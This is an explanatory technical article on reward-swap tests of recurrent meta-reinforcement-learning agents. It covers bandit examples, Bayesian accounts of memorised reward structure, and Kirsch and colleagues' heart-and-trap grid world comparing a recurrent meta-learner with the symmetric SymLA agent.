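# Reward-swap tests of recurrent meta-reinforcement-learning agents: what they measure and what they can show

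## Agents that learn inside their own memory

In a reward-swap test, an experimenter swaps the rewards of two objects or actions, keeps reporting the new rewards truthfully, and watches whether a trained reinforcement-learning agent changes its choices. The test matters most for recurrent meta-learners, which are neural networks with a memory. Researchers train them over many tasks so that they can learn a new task using their memory alone, with their weights frozen. Such an agent can earn a high score either by learning from the rewards it receives or because training has already fixed in its weights which objects or actions are rewarded.

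In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that makes decisions in an environment. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into a probability for each action. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) tested one of the first recurrent meta-learners in a maze, where the observation is a small colour image and the actions move the agent. The agent gets a reward of +1 for reaching a target block, −0.001 for hitting a wall and −0.04 for every time step, so wandering lowers the total reward. An episode is one attempt, from the starting point until the agent finds the target or runs out of time.

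Ordinary training improves the policy by adjusting the network's weights in small steps over many episodes. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the simple example of an agent that must walk to one unknown point on a circle. A standard algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to learn this task. If the point then moves, the weights still encode a route to the old location, and training has to resume.

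### The two loops

Meta-reinforcement learning puts one learning process inside another. The outer loop draws a task from a collection, lets the agent act in it for a period that Beck and colleagues call a lifetime, and then adjusts the agent's weights so that it will earn more reward over future lifetimes. The inner loop is whatever happens within one lifetime, which usually contains several episodes of the same task. During a lifetime, the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes. The hidden state is the pattern of activity that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next. The outer loop runs during meta-training. In meta-testing, the experimenter freezes the weights permanently and gives the agent a task to act in.

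Two groups published this method in November 2016. Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, named it RL² because a slow reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the network's weights and a fast one then runs in its activations. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, at DeepMind, called it deep meta-reinforcement learning in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. The terminology still varies. Duan and colleagues call a lifetime a "trial", while Wang and colleagues call it an "episode". Wang and colleagues trace the approach to Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues, who in 2001 trained recurrent networks on families of prediction problems and gave them, at each step, the correct answer to the previous example. After enough training, those networks improved on new problems without any change to their weights. The 2016 methods replaced the correct answer with the agent's own last action and the reward it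 brought.

Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, describe such an agent as a single function:

$$(a_t, h_t) = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

At step $t$, the network takes in its previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, the current observation $o_t$, the previous action $a_{t-1}$ and the previous reward $r_{t-1}$. It produces an action $a_t$ and a new hidden state $h_t$, and the weights $\theta$ determine how it computes both. In an ordinary agent, the weights hold the policy, and a separate, hand-written algorithm changes them. In a recurrent meta-reinforcement-learning agent, the weights hold the learning algorithm, and the hidden state holds the policy that algorithm has learned so far.

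Meta-training looks for the weights that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{e \sim p(e)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]\right]$$

where $e$ is a task, $p(e)$ is the distribution from which the outer loop draws tasks, and $L$ is the number of steps in a lifetime. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. The inner expectation averages over chance within a task, including the agent's own random choices, and the outer one averages over tasks. Because the sum runs over the whole lifetime, a poor first episode can be worth its cost if it yields information for the later ones. (Some versions leave the first few episodes out of the sum, so that exploring is free.) The expression has no term for learning as such. Weights that collect the same total without using $r_{t-1}$ at all score exactly as well.

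The agent receives its previous reward as an input because the tasks often differ in what they reward, and the agent isn't told which task it is in. When the observation doesn't reveal the task, the rewards are the only evidence. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the reward input and leaving the other inputs in place, and performance on their bandit problems (described below) fell to chance. The previous action is also an input, because the agent samples its actions at random from the policy's probabilities, and a reward is of little use to the network without a record of which action earned it.

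During meta-training, the outer loop therefore uses reward to update the weights, and the network also receives reward as an input. Once the weights are frozen, reward is just another number in the input, and the weights determine how it affects behaviour.

The agent's memory also has to carry over between episodes. In the maze experiment, the layout and target stayed fixed for the two episodes of a lifetime, so the best plan was to explore in the first and walk straight to the target in the second. A network whose hidden state was reset between episodes would have to search again. Duan and colleagues therefore kept the state across episodes and cleared it only when a new maze began. On 1,000 mazes generated separately from the training set, their best run averaged 52.4 steps in successful first episodes and 39.1 in successful second ones. The agent sometimes lost track of the target's location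 and explored again.

### Ten pulls of a two-armed bandit

The simplest setting for observing this is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. The agent chooses among a few arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and it does not know the probabilities. Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 48 units on two-armed bandits. For each lifetime, they drew the two probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then let the agent make 100 pulls. After 20,000 lifetimes, they set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new bandits.

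According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a network whose meta-training reaches its optimum mimics the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected total reward given how the tasks were drawn. If the reward probabilities are drawn uniformly, the Bayesian estimate for an arm is the number of rewards plus one, divided by the number of pulls plus two. Suppose arm A gives a reward with probability 0.3, arm B with probability 0.8, and the lifetime is ten pulls. An agent close to the optimum might then produce the following run.

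| Pull | Arm | Reward | Estimate for A afterwards | Estimate for B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 7 | B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 8 | B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 9 | B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The agent chooses A arbitrarily for its first pull. That pull is rewarded, so the agent chooses A again, but the second pull is not rewarded. The two estimates are now equal, and the agent switches to B because it has never tried B and would learn more from it than from a third pull of A. The next two pulls are rewarded. The fifth is not, but the agent stays with B because B has been rewarded on two of its three pulls and its estimate, 0.60, is above A's 0.50. After the unrewarded ninth pull, B's estimate is still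 higher, at 0.67.

The network's weights do not change between the first pull and the last. The network need not store the estimates in the table's form, but its hidden state has to carry something equivalent, such as a running record of how often each arm has given a reward. If we cleared the hidden state, swapped the two arms' probabilities and started again, the same weights would most likely end up choosing A. This improvement, within a lifetime and from memory alone, is in-context learning.

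Measured results come close to this ideal. Duan and colleagues report that on five-armed bandits with ten pulls their agent collected 6.7 on average over 1,000 problems, against 5.0 for random pulling and 6.6 for an approximation to the Gittins index, a classical Bayesian solution. On the two-armed problems with 100 pulls, the agents of Wang and colleagues lost less reward than two well-known hand-designed algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, though more than the Gittins index. (That figure averages the best five of 100 training configurations, so it describes what the method can reach more than what it reliably gives.)

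### What sits in the weights and what sits in the memory

Some of what such an agent knows about rewards comes from training rather than from its current lifetime. Another experiment by Wang and colleagues, with eleven arms, shows this. One of the first ten arms, the target, gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh arm gave only between 0.1 and 1, but its reward identified the target: 0.2 meant that arm 2 was the target, and so on. Each lifetime lasted five pulls. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first, despite its low reward, and then pulled the target for the remaining four pulls.

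The target changed from lifetime to lifetime, so the agent could only identify it in context. The eleventh arm was informative in every lifetime, and the agent chose it before seeing any reward, so its knowledge of that arm's role must have come from its weights. This knowledge is the product of in-weights learning, meaning whatever the outer loop has fixed in the network during meta-training. That training would not have prepared the agent for a bandit whose informative arm was the fourth.

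A task's reward assignment is the mapping from its objects, actions or outcomes to the rewards they give. In the eleven-armed bandit, part of the assignment was constant across tasks and part of it varied. In other tasks the constant part is smaller. Wang and colleagues also adapted an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow ran on monkeys. The agent sees two images, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other −1 throughout the lifetime, and each new lifetime brings new images. Successful agents chose the image with the positive reward from the second round onwards, even when neither image had appeared in training. The rule that exactly one image gives a positive reward could be stored in the weights, but the agent had to learn which image it was from the first round's reward.

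Theory gives some idea of when a network relies on its weights and when it relies on its context. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) models one predictor that stores answers in its weights, another that reads them from the context, and a gate that selects between them. The network uses the stored answer where it has seen enough data to predict well from its weights. In-context learning appears where data on each case are scarce but the training set is diverse and the context helps. Longer training on the scarce cases can then shift the network from context to weights. The experiments used transformers, including language models, not recurrent agents trained by reward, so it is only plausible that the findings apply to those agents.

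Since 2016, the field has come to be called "in-context reinforcement learning". *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits Michael Laskin and colleagues with coining the term in 2023, and reports that most newer systems use transformers instead of recurrent networks. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) observes that the models are usually still small and that researchers train them from scratch in games or simulated robotics. According to the survey, the early recurrent agents did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks. One hypothesis in the survey is that the network identifies which training task the current one most resembles, then acts as if it were in that task. Newer agents generalise further, and the survey lists the reason as an open problem.

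Test tasks that contradict the training tasks provide stronger evidence. Laskin and colleagues tested their agent on bandits whose best arms were the opposite of those in training, and it still improved as its context grew. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, argue that memory of the training tasks cannot explain such a result. However, Laskin and colleagues' agent was a transformer trained to imitate the histories of existing learning algorithms. Training by reward alone does not constrain a network to obtain reward by imitating a learning algorithm.

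Run and Ding (2026) argue in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that neither average return nor success on held-out tasks is enough to show that an agent adapts when its environment changes. In the bandit control described earlier, removing the reward input reduced the agents to chance because neither arm was better on average, so a fixed preference didn't help. If one arm had been better in every training task, an agent could have scored just as well without the reward input. Kirsch and colleagues built a small grid world in which a heart always gave a reward and a trap always gave a penalty, until the experimenters swapped the reward and the penalty. The swap tests whether a recurrent meta-learner that does well has learned how to learn from reward or has learned which objects are rewarding.

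## Why meta-training can store the rewards instead of a way to learn them

Kirsch and colleagues use a two-armed bandit example to explain how a recurrent meta-learner can end up not learning at all. In the example, a recurrent network is meta-trained only on bandits whose first arm pays far more on average than the second. The trained network raises its probability of pulling the first arm immediately, whatever rewards it receives. This is optimal on bandits of the same kind but fails completely when the second arm pays more. Kirsch and colleagues argued this from the structure of the network without running an experiment, but we can use some simple numbers to see why it should happen.

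Suppose the first arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1 in every training task, and a lifetime is 100 pulls. A network that always pulls the first arm collects 90 rewards on average. A network that starts with no preference has to try the second arm at least occasionally to learn how often it gives a reward, and each of those pulls earns 0.8 less on average than pulling the first arm. The fixed preference therefore scores higher on the meta-training objective than learning from scratch, so the outer loop trains the network towards it.

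Kirsch and colleagues contrast this with REINFORCE, a hand-written learning algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. REINFORCE applies the same rule to every action, so it can learn to favour the first arm only from the rewards that arm has given. In an ordinary recurrent network, each action has its own weights, so the outer loop can build in a preference for the first arm directly.

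### One function for every task

This problem also occurs outside bandits. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) describes it in supervised meta-learning, where a model gets a few labelled examples of a new task and must then label further inputs from that task. In one of the paper's tasks, the model sees a picture of a rotated object and must give its angle relative to a reference pose. The reference pose is arbitrary, so the model needs the labelled examples when the object is new. But the training set contains so few objects that a network can memorise the reference pose of each one, recognise the object in the picture and give the angle without using the examples. Yin and colleagues found that two standard meta-learning methods often learned this kind of solution, and in some cases their performance on new tasks was close to random.

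This failure can occur when a single function can solve all the training tasks from the test input alone. Yin and colleagues call tasks "mutually exclusive" when no such function exists. Image-classification benchmarks usually make tasks mutually exclusive by shuffling the labels, so that cats might be class 1 in one task and class 4 in the next. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) extends the argument to networks with an external memory. When the tasks aren't mutually exclusive, the simplest way for the model to do well is to learn one function for all of them.

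In reinforcement learning, the agent's past rewards take the place of the labelled examples. The equivalent condition is that a single policy can ignore reward and still do as well as possible in every training task. The skewed bandit meets this condition, because "pull the first arm" is such a policy. No such policy exists for the task adapted from Harlow's monkey experiments, because the rewarded image changes between lifetimes.

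Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as $I(\hat{y}^*; \mathcal{D} \mid x^*, \theta) = 0$. In words, once we know the test input $x^*$ and the weights $\theta$, the task's examples $\mathcal{D}$ carry no information about the model's prediction $\hat{y}^*$. For a recurrent agent, the corresponding statement is

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1}, r_{1:t-1}) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1}, r'_{1:t-1})$$

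for any two reward sequences $r$ and $r'$. If we replace the rewards in the agent's history and leave everything else in place, its action probabilities stay the same. A memorised reward structure is a reward assignment that meta-training has stored in the weights and that the agent acts on in this way, whatever rewards arrive later. The memorisation can also be partial. An agent might ignore reward when choosing between two particular objects and still use it to find out where they are.

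An agent that still learns from rewards can look the same at first if it has a strong expectation about which arm is better. If the first arm has nearly always given more reward, this agent will also start with that arm, and may stay with it after one or two disappointing pulls. A single early choice therefore can't distinguish it from an agent that has stored the rewards, but only the agent that still learns will change its choice after enough contrary rewards.

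Memorisation also differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples from the same source. Yin and colleagues' memorising network can handle new pictures of the objects it trained on, and fails only when the object is new. A stored reward assignment can be even harder to detect. If the same kind of object gives the reward in every task, an agent that has stored this fact will do as well in new layouts as in old ones, so its performance will not drop on held-out tasks from the same collection.

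The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose may not carry over either. They penalise the information held in a model's weights during training, arguing that a memorising model has to hold more there than an adaptive one. This makes sense for reference poses, since each additional training object adds another pose to store. But a reward assignment that never changes is one fact, however many tasks there are, so the penalty would probably do little to stop a model from memorising it.

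### The task distribution as a prior

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give a more general account of what meta-training produces. Take all the training lifetimes that happen to begin with the same history. The tasks behind them are not a typical sample from the task distribution $p(e)$. Tasks that often produce this history are over-represented, in exactly the proportions given by Bayes' rule:

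$$p(e \mid x_{1:t}) \propto p(e \mid x_{1:t-1})\; p(x_t \mid e, x_{1:t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, including the reward, given the actions it has taken. To earn the most reward on average after a given history, the network has to respond as if it held these probabilities. A network trained to optimality therefore acts like a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution of training tasks.

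Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a small recurrent network that they trained to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases. The ideal prediction follows the same formula as the estimates in the bandit table above, so an ideal predictor only has to count heads and tails. When they plotted the network's memory states, they found a grid much like the grid of possible counts.

The account holds if the network can represent the optimal solution and training fully converges to it. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states both conditions. Ortega and colleagues themselves call the second assumption very strong. That assumption seems reasonable for small bandit and prediction problems, since Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues found in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) that trained recurrent networks were almost indistinguishable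 from the optimal solution.

We can use the Bayesian account to calculate how much contrary evidence an ideal agent needs. Suppose there are two objects, red and blue, and only two possible reward assignments. The usual assignment gives +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the swapped one exchanges these values. Touching an object gives the reward that fits the assignment in force with probability 0.8 and the opposite reward with probability 0.2.

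When the agent touches red, it gets −1 with probability 0.2 under the usual assignment and 0.8 under the swapped one. Each contrary observation therefore multiplies the odds of the swap by 4. The table shows the agent's probability for the swap after a run of contrary observations, for three different training distributions.

| Contrary observations | Swap in 5% of training tasks (19 to 1 against) | Swap in 0.1% of training tasks (999 to 1 against) | Swap in no training task |
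|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 2 | 46% | 1.6% | 0 |
| 3 | 77% | 6% | 0 |
| 4 | 93% | 20% | 0 |
| 5 | 98% | 51% | 0 |

Touching either object is equally informative here, so the agent should switch to blue as soon as the swap is more likely than not. Each contrary observation multiplies the odds of a swap by 4, and each observation that fits the usual assignment divides them by 4. If the prior odds are 19 to 1 against the swap, the agent should switch once contrary observations outnumber the others by three, which brings the odds to 64 to 19 in favour. At 999 to 1, it needs a lead of five, which brings the odds to 1,024 to 999. At 999,999 to 1, it needs a lead of ten. In a swapped task, one observation in five points the wrong way, so reaching leads of three and five takes about five and eight observations on average.

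The last column stays at zero because multiplying zero by 4 gives zero. The training support is the set of tasks with a probability above zero under $p(e)$, and the ideal agent can only come to believe reward assignments from those tasks. It adapts slowly to an assignment that is rare within the support and never adapts to one outside it, however much feedback it gets.

In practice the boundary is less clear, because training uses only a finite sample of tasks. If the swap has a probability of one in a million and meta-training runs for 20,000 lifetimes, there is a 98% chance that the network is never trained on it, even though the swap is in the support.

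### When finding out doesn't pay

The odds calculation assumes that the agent receives contrary feedback. In the example, it does so by touching its favourite object. In other tasks, it has to try an option that looks worse, and it can lose more reward by doing so than it later gains from the information.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied this in *Learning Not to Learn* using a two-armed bandit. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0. The risky arm's average reward is drawn once per lifetime from a normal distribution with mean −1 and then stays fixed, and each pull adds random noise. Pulling the safe arm gives no information about the risky one, so the agent can only learn about the risky arm by pulling it.

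Suppose the risky arm's average varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 1. It is then the better arm in about 16% of tasks. Suppose also, generously, that one pull reveals its average exactly. That pull earns 1 less on average than pulling the safe arm. Knowing the average then gains the agent about 0.083 per later pull, averaged over all tasks. The gain is small because the safe arm is better in most tasks. The agent needs about twelve more pulls to make up the loss, so if a lifetime lasts only ten pulls, the best policy is never to try the risky arm. Noisier pulls would make trying it even less worthwhile.

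So the optimal agent may not discover a reward assignment even if it is fairly common in training. Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent agents under many combinations of noise and variation between tasks, and the agents closely followed the theory. Some explored and learned, while others always chose the safe arm. Longer lifetimes made learning worthwhile under more of the conditions. The same happened in a maze with a low reward in a fixed place and higher rewards in places that varied. Agents trained with short lifetimes kept walking to the low reward, while those trained with longer lifetimes searched for the higher ones.

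They also trained 1,000 networks with different random starting weights on bandits where learning was only slightly better than not learning. Some of the networks explored, and the rest never pulled the risky arm. On bandits further from the point where learning and not learning do equally well, all the networks behaved alike. Near that point, whether an agent learns from reward can depend on the random seed, so a result from one trained network is weak evidence about the training method.

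Yin and colleagues treat memorisation as a failure of meta-learning, whereas Lange and Sprekeler point out that it is often the correct solution to the training tasks. Lange and Sprekeler's description seems more accurate for the skewed bandit. The network has optimised the objective the researchers set, and problems arise when they expect it to handle something else.

### How uneven tasks slow the learning of context

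Training can also store a preference when the best policy would have none. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, show this mathematically in an appendix to their work on training language models to use what they have learned from earlier tasks. They analyse a very small problem with two actions and two contexts. The context is a pair of numbers that the agent sees before acting, either (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6), and these numbers are the rewards for actions 1 and 2. The first context appears with probability $\rho$ and the second with probability $1-\rho$. The policy has four parameters:

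$$\pi(a = 1 \mid z) = \sigma(w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2 + b_1 - b_2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ let the choice depend on the context $z$. The biases $b_1$ and $b_2$ have the same effect in both contexts, so they can only express a general preference for one action.

Chen and colleagues follow the average path of REINFORCE with all four parameters starting at zero. When $\rho = 1/2$, the two contexts push the biases in opposite directions with equal force, and the biases stay at zero. The two weights receive the same push, so they stay equal, and their common value $w$ grows at the rate

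$$\dot{w} = 0.02\,\sigma'(0.2w)$$

The slope $\sigma'$ of the logistic function is always positive, so $w$ never stops growing. In each context, the log-odds of the better action equal $0.2w$, so the probability of choosing it approaches 1. With balanced tasks, the policy therefore ends up depending entirely on the context.

With $\rho = 0.8$, the pushes on the biases no longer cancel, and training starts to build a preference for action 1. At the starting values, the equations show the log-odds of the better action rising at a rate of 0.076 in the common context and falling at 0.074 in the rare one, so the agent initially gets worse in the rare context. Under balanced training, both rise at 0.001. The general preference grows about 75 times faster than this because the biases act with full strength in both contexts, while the numbers that distinguish the contexts differ by only 0.2.

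When $\rho = 0.8$, an agent that always chooses action 1 earns 0.56 on average during training, only slightly less than the 0.60 earned by one that always reads the context correctly. If the proportions of the two contexts are then reversed, the first agent's average falls to 0.44 and the second's stays at 0.60.

Given unlimited time, REINFORCE overcomes the preference. Both log-odds eventually grow without bound, though the biases never return to zero. But in a simulation with $\rho = 0.8$, the preference for action 1 still overrode the rare context after 800,000 updates. When Chen and colleagues added weight decay, a common penalty that keeps parameters small, the preference became permanent. Agents trained with $\rho$ at 0.3 or below, or at 0.7 or above, strongly favoured one action in both contexts. At 0.4 and 0.6, the imbalance barely affected how well the agents coped with other proportions.

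This agent has an easier job than a recurrent meta-learner, which has to infer the rewards from experience instead of seeing them in advance. A preference could plausibly also crowd out evidence that an agent has to collect and remember, but the proof doesn't cover that case. The thresholds are also specific to this four-parameter model, so researchers can't assume that an imbalance of 0.6 is safe for a large network.

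### Histories that never occur in training

Neither the Bayesian account nor the training objective guarantees that the agent will learn from rewards which object is better, and this matters for reward swaps. Suppose the red object is better than the blue one in every training task. If feedback is right only 80% of the time, red will sometimes give −1 by chance, and in about one lifetime in 3,000 it will do so on all of the agent's first five touches. Staying with red is still the right choice in all of those lifetimes. Noisy feedback combined with a constant assignment therefore trains the agent to disregard contrary rewards.

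If feedback is always right, red never gives −1 during training. If red later gives −1, Bayes' rule can't determine what to believe, because applying it would mean dividing zero by zero. Ortega and colleagues set up their theory to avoid histories with probability zero. They also note that a network's response to a combination of input and memory state that never occurred in training depends on how the network generalises.

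When feedback is reliable, the training objective gives the same score to a policy that always goes to red and one that starts with red but moves to blue if red gives −1. Both take the same actions and earn the same rewards in every training lifetime. They behave differently only when someone swaps the rewards. The first policy then keeps losing, while the second recovers after one mistake. An ideal Bayesian agent never revises a prior of zero, but we can't infer from this which of the two policies a real network has learned.

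Kirsch and colleagues expect an ordinary recurrent network to learn something like the first policy, because nothing in its structure makes it treat the two objects alike. Networks can also generalise the other way. The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues discusses a transformer that did so with reversed bandits, but that transformer had learned by imitation. Exchanging the rewards and observing the response tests which way an agent generalises when it has been trained by reward alone on a constant assignment.

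## The heart-and-trap experiment

Kirsch and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2021 and published it in June 2022 in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on AI. Their grid world contains two objects, a heart and a trap. Collecting the heart gives +1 and the trap −1, and nothing else gives any reward. In every episode, the agent and both objects start in random positions. The agent sees the grid as an image made of binary channels (layers of zeros and ones), with one marking its own position, one the heart's and one the trap's. The names "heart" and "trap" are labels for human readers, and for the network the objects differ only in their channel and reward.

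Because the positions are random, the agent can't memorise a route and has to use the image in every episode. It doesn't have to use the rewards, since the heart gives +1 in every training lifetime.

Kirsch and colleagues trained their agents with evolution strategies, a method that improves a network's weights by random variation. At each outer step, a program makes 512 noisy copies of the current weights, runs each for ten lifetimes of 500 steps, and moves the weights towards the copies that collected the most reward. The method suits long lifetimes because it doesn't have to store every step of a lifetime to calculate an update. The grid-world training ran for 20,000 outer steps, or about 100 million lifetimes, and the heart was the rewarding object in all of them.

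They then froze the weights. With the original rewards, the recurrent meta-learner went straight to the heart in every episode of its lifetime. They then ran the same network with the rewards swapped, so that the heart gave −1 and the trap +1. The agent still collected the heart, so its rewards became negative.

In training, always going to the heart earns as much as switching after a penalty, and this network had learned the inflexible policy. It also had plenty of evidence against going to the heart. If an episode took ten steps, for example, a lifetime would contain about fifty penalties.

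The failure doesn't contradict the original claims for the method. Wang and colleagues set out to show that such agents do well on tasks from the training distribution or slight modifications of it. Swapping the rewards exchanges only two numbers, but it is a large change to the task because the best behaviour in training becomes the worst possible behaviour in the test.

### Why the score falls below zero

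The negative score is more informative than a low positive score or a score of zero would be. Let $p_+$ be the share of episodes in which the agent collects the object worth +1, and $p_-$ the share in which it collects the object worth −1. The average reward per episode is then

$$\bar{r} = p_+ - p_-$$

An agent that ignores rewards and the difference between the objects has an average score of zero, however well or badly it moves. The heart and the trap are equally likely to be in any given place, so the agent collects them equally often. The table gives the scores that some simple behaviours would produce.

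| Behaviour | Original rewards | Swapped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the heart in 95% of episodes and the trap in 5% | +0.90 | −0.90 |
| Wanders and collects either object equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the heart until it gives −1, then to the trap | +1 | −1 in the first episode, +1 afterwards |

An agent could therefore score near zero after the swap because it was confused by rewards it never received in training, because it had stopped moving, or because it was avoiding both objects, which would be a modest but real response to the penalties. To score well below zero, however, an agent has to tell the objects apart and find its way to the one that gives a penalty. The recurrent meta-learner had kept its skill at collecting hearts and was still using it after hearts began to give a penalty.

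The agent would have scored higher by standing still. Steps carry no penalty in this grid world, so just learning to stop collecting things would have raised its score to zero.

An agent could also score negatively because it learns from its rewards in the wrong direction and seeks out whatever has just given a penalty. Such an agent would have gone to the trap under the original rewards. The recurrent meta-learner instead collected the heart under both assignments, and its result under the original rewards rules this explanation out.

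The size of the negative score matters too. If the agent ignores reward completely, its two averages should be equal in size and opposite in sign, such as +0.90 and −0.90. A drop from +0.90 to −0.40 would suggest that the penalties had some effect, whether through learning or confusion. Kirsch and colleagues report that the rewards turned negative but don't make this comparison. An average over a whole lifetime can also mislead. An agent that gets −1 throughout the first half and +1 throughout the second averages zero, even though it has learned the new rewards. To show learning, experimenters need to plot reward over the lifetime, as Kirsch and colleagues did.

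The results cover three meta-training runs and 100 meta-testing runs. The test runs give a fairly precise estimate of how the trained networks behave. But three meta-training runs are a small sample for a claim about recurrent meta-learners in general, especially since Lange and Sprekeler found that near some boundaries the random seed determines whether an agent learns.

### How the symmetric agent works

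Kirsch and colleagues compared the recurrent meta-learner with their own agent, the symmetric learning agent (SymLA). An ordinary network layer has a separate weight for each input-output pair, so meta-training can make it treat the heart and trap channels differently. SymLA replaces each weight with a small recurrent network, or cell. Each cell has its own hidden state of 16 numbers, but all cells share the same trained parameters $\theta$.

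Let $h_{ij}$ be the state of the cell between input $i$ and output $j$. In one step of the environment, SymLA does the following:

1. Each cell receives the current value of its input, $o_i$, and a number $u_j$ that is 1 if the agent's last action was $j$ and 0 otherwise. Every cell also receives the last reward, $r$.
2. The cell receives two messages left over from the previous round. The forward message $\overrightarrow{m}_j$ combines information from all the cells attached to output $j$, and the backward message $\overleftarrow{m}_i$ does the same for input $i$.
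3. The cell updates its state using the shared parameters:

$$h_{ij} \leftarrow f_\theta\left(h_{ij},\, o_i,\, u_j,\, r,\, \overrightarrow{m}_j,\, \overleftarrow{m}_i\right)$$

4. From its new state, the cell computes a forward and a backward contribution of eight numbers each. The network adds these up to form the next messages:

$$\overrightarrow{m}_j = \sum_i g_\theta(h_{ij}), \qquad \overleftarrow{m}_i = \sum_j k_\theta(h_{ij})$$

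5. The network repeats the update and the messages once more, so that information from one cell can reach others before the agent acts. The first number in each forward message then determines the probability of the corresponding action, and the agent samples one.

The forward messages carry information from the observation towards the action, as activations do in an ordinary network. The backward messages resemble the error signals of backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight contributed to an error. Researchers fix the content of backpropagation's signals and the rule for using them, whereas in SymLA meta-training shapes both through $\theta$.

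If the grid is five squares by five and the agent has four actions, the three channels give 3 × 25 = 75 inputs, so the network has 75 × 4 = 300 cells, with 4,800 numbers in their hidden states. The code in the paper's appendix implies that $\theta$ contains only about 2,600 numbers. A larger grid would add cells without adding to $\theta$.

None of those 2,600 numbers is specific to the heart channel or to any action. The cells start each lifetime in random states, so the outer loop can't set some of them up to favour hearts. A cell on the heart channel can come to behave differently from one on the trap channel only because of what it receives during the lifetime. Meta-training therefore can't store the fact that hearts give +1. For the agent to earn any reward, meta-training has to find a rule by which cells change in response to reward.

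Kirsch and colleagues did not analyse the learned rule in the grid world, but one way it might work is roughly as follows. Suppose the agent moves right, reaches the heart and gets +1. All the cells receive that reward, but only some were connected both to an active input and to the action just taken. If $\theta$ makes those cells support the action more strongly in future, the agent will tend to repeat actions that earned reward.

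Under the original rewards, SymLA began each lifetime with rewards near zero and then improved. After the swap, it again improved, this time by learning to collect the trap.

| Agent | Heart +1, trap −1 (as in training) | Heart −1, trap +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent meta-learner | Collects hearts from the start | Still collects hearts, and its rewards are negative |
| SymLA | Starts near zero and learns to collect hearts | Starts near zero and learns to collect traps |

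SymLA scores near zero at first because it does not yet know what anything does, which is the confusion described above. The later rise in its rewards is the evidence of learning. Once it has learned the task under the original rewards, its success after the swap also follows from its design, which treats the two object channels alike.

### What the symmetry costs

SymLA has to learn much more than the value of two objects. Its design treats all inputs alike and all actions alike, so in each lifetime it must also learn which inputs mark its own position, which action moves it left, and which inputs represent neighbouring squares. The recurrent meta-learner already has this information in its weights. In the original task, SymLA did not match the recurrent meta-learner's rate of reward within 500 steps. Kirsch and colleagues would expect it to catch up in a long enough lifetime if it had learned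 a general-purpose algorithm, but they did not test a lifetime that long.

Whether the slow start is worth it depends on how often the rewards change between tasks. As a hypothetical example, suppose the recurrent agent averages +0.9 under the original rewards and −0.9 under the swapped ones, while SymLA averages +0.3 under both. If a share $q$ of tasks is swapped, the recurrent agent averages $0.9(1-2q)$, so it outperforms SymLA when fewer than a third of the tasks are swapped.

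SymLA also needs more computation. If it has as many cells as the recurrent meta-learner has weights, it runs slower by a factor of $N^2$ in both training and testing, where $N$ is the size of a cell's state. With $N = 16$, that factor is 256. Kirsch and colleagues point out that SymLA may need fewer cells than this, because each cell can hold more information than a single weight.

Identical cells may cause a further problem. Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2024) argue in *Structurally Flexible Neural Networks* that the cells' states can drift towards the same values. Two cells attached to the same input receive much the same information, so if their states become similar, the outputs they feed do too. Those outputs then send back similar signals, which make the states even more alike, and the network can no longer distinguish between its actions. SymLA's results show that its cells can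 stay different in a small grid world, but the risk is greater in networks with several layers. Capacity is another concern, because researchers can give SymLA more trained parameters only by enlarging the cell, which makes every copy slower to run.

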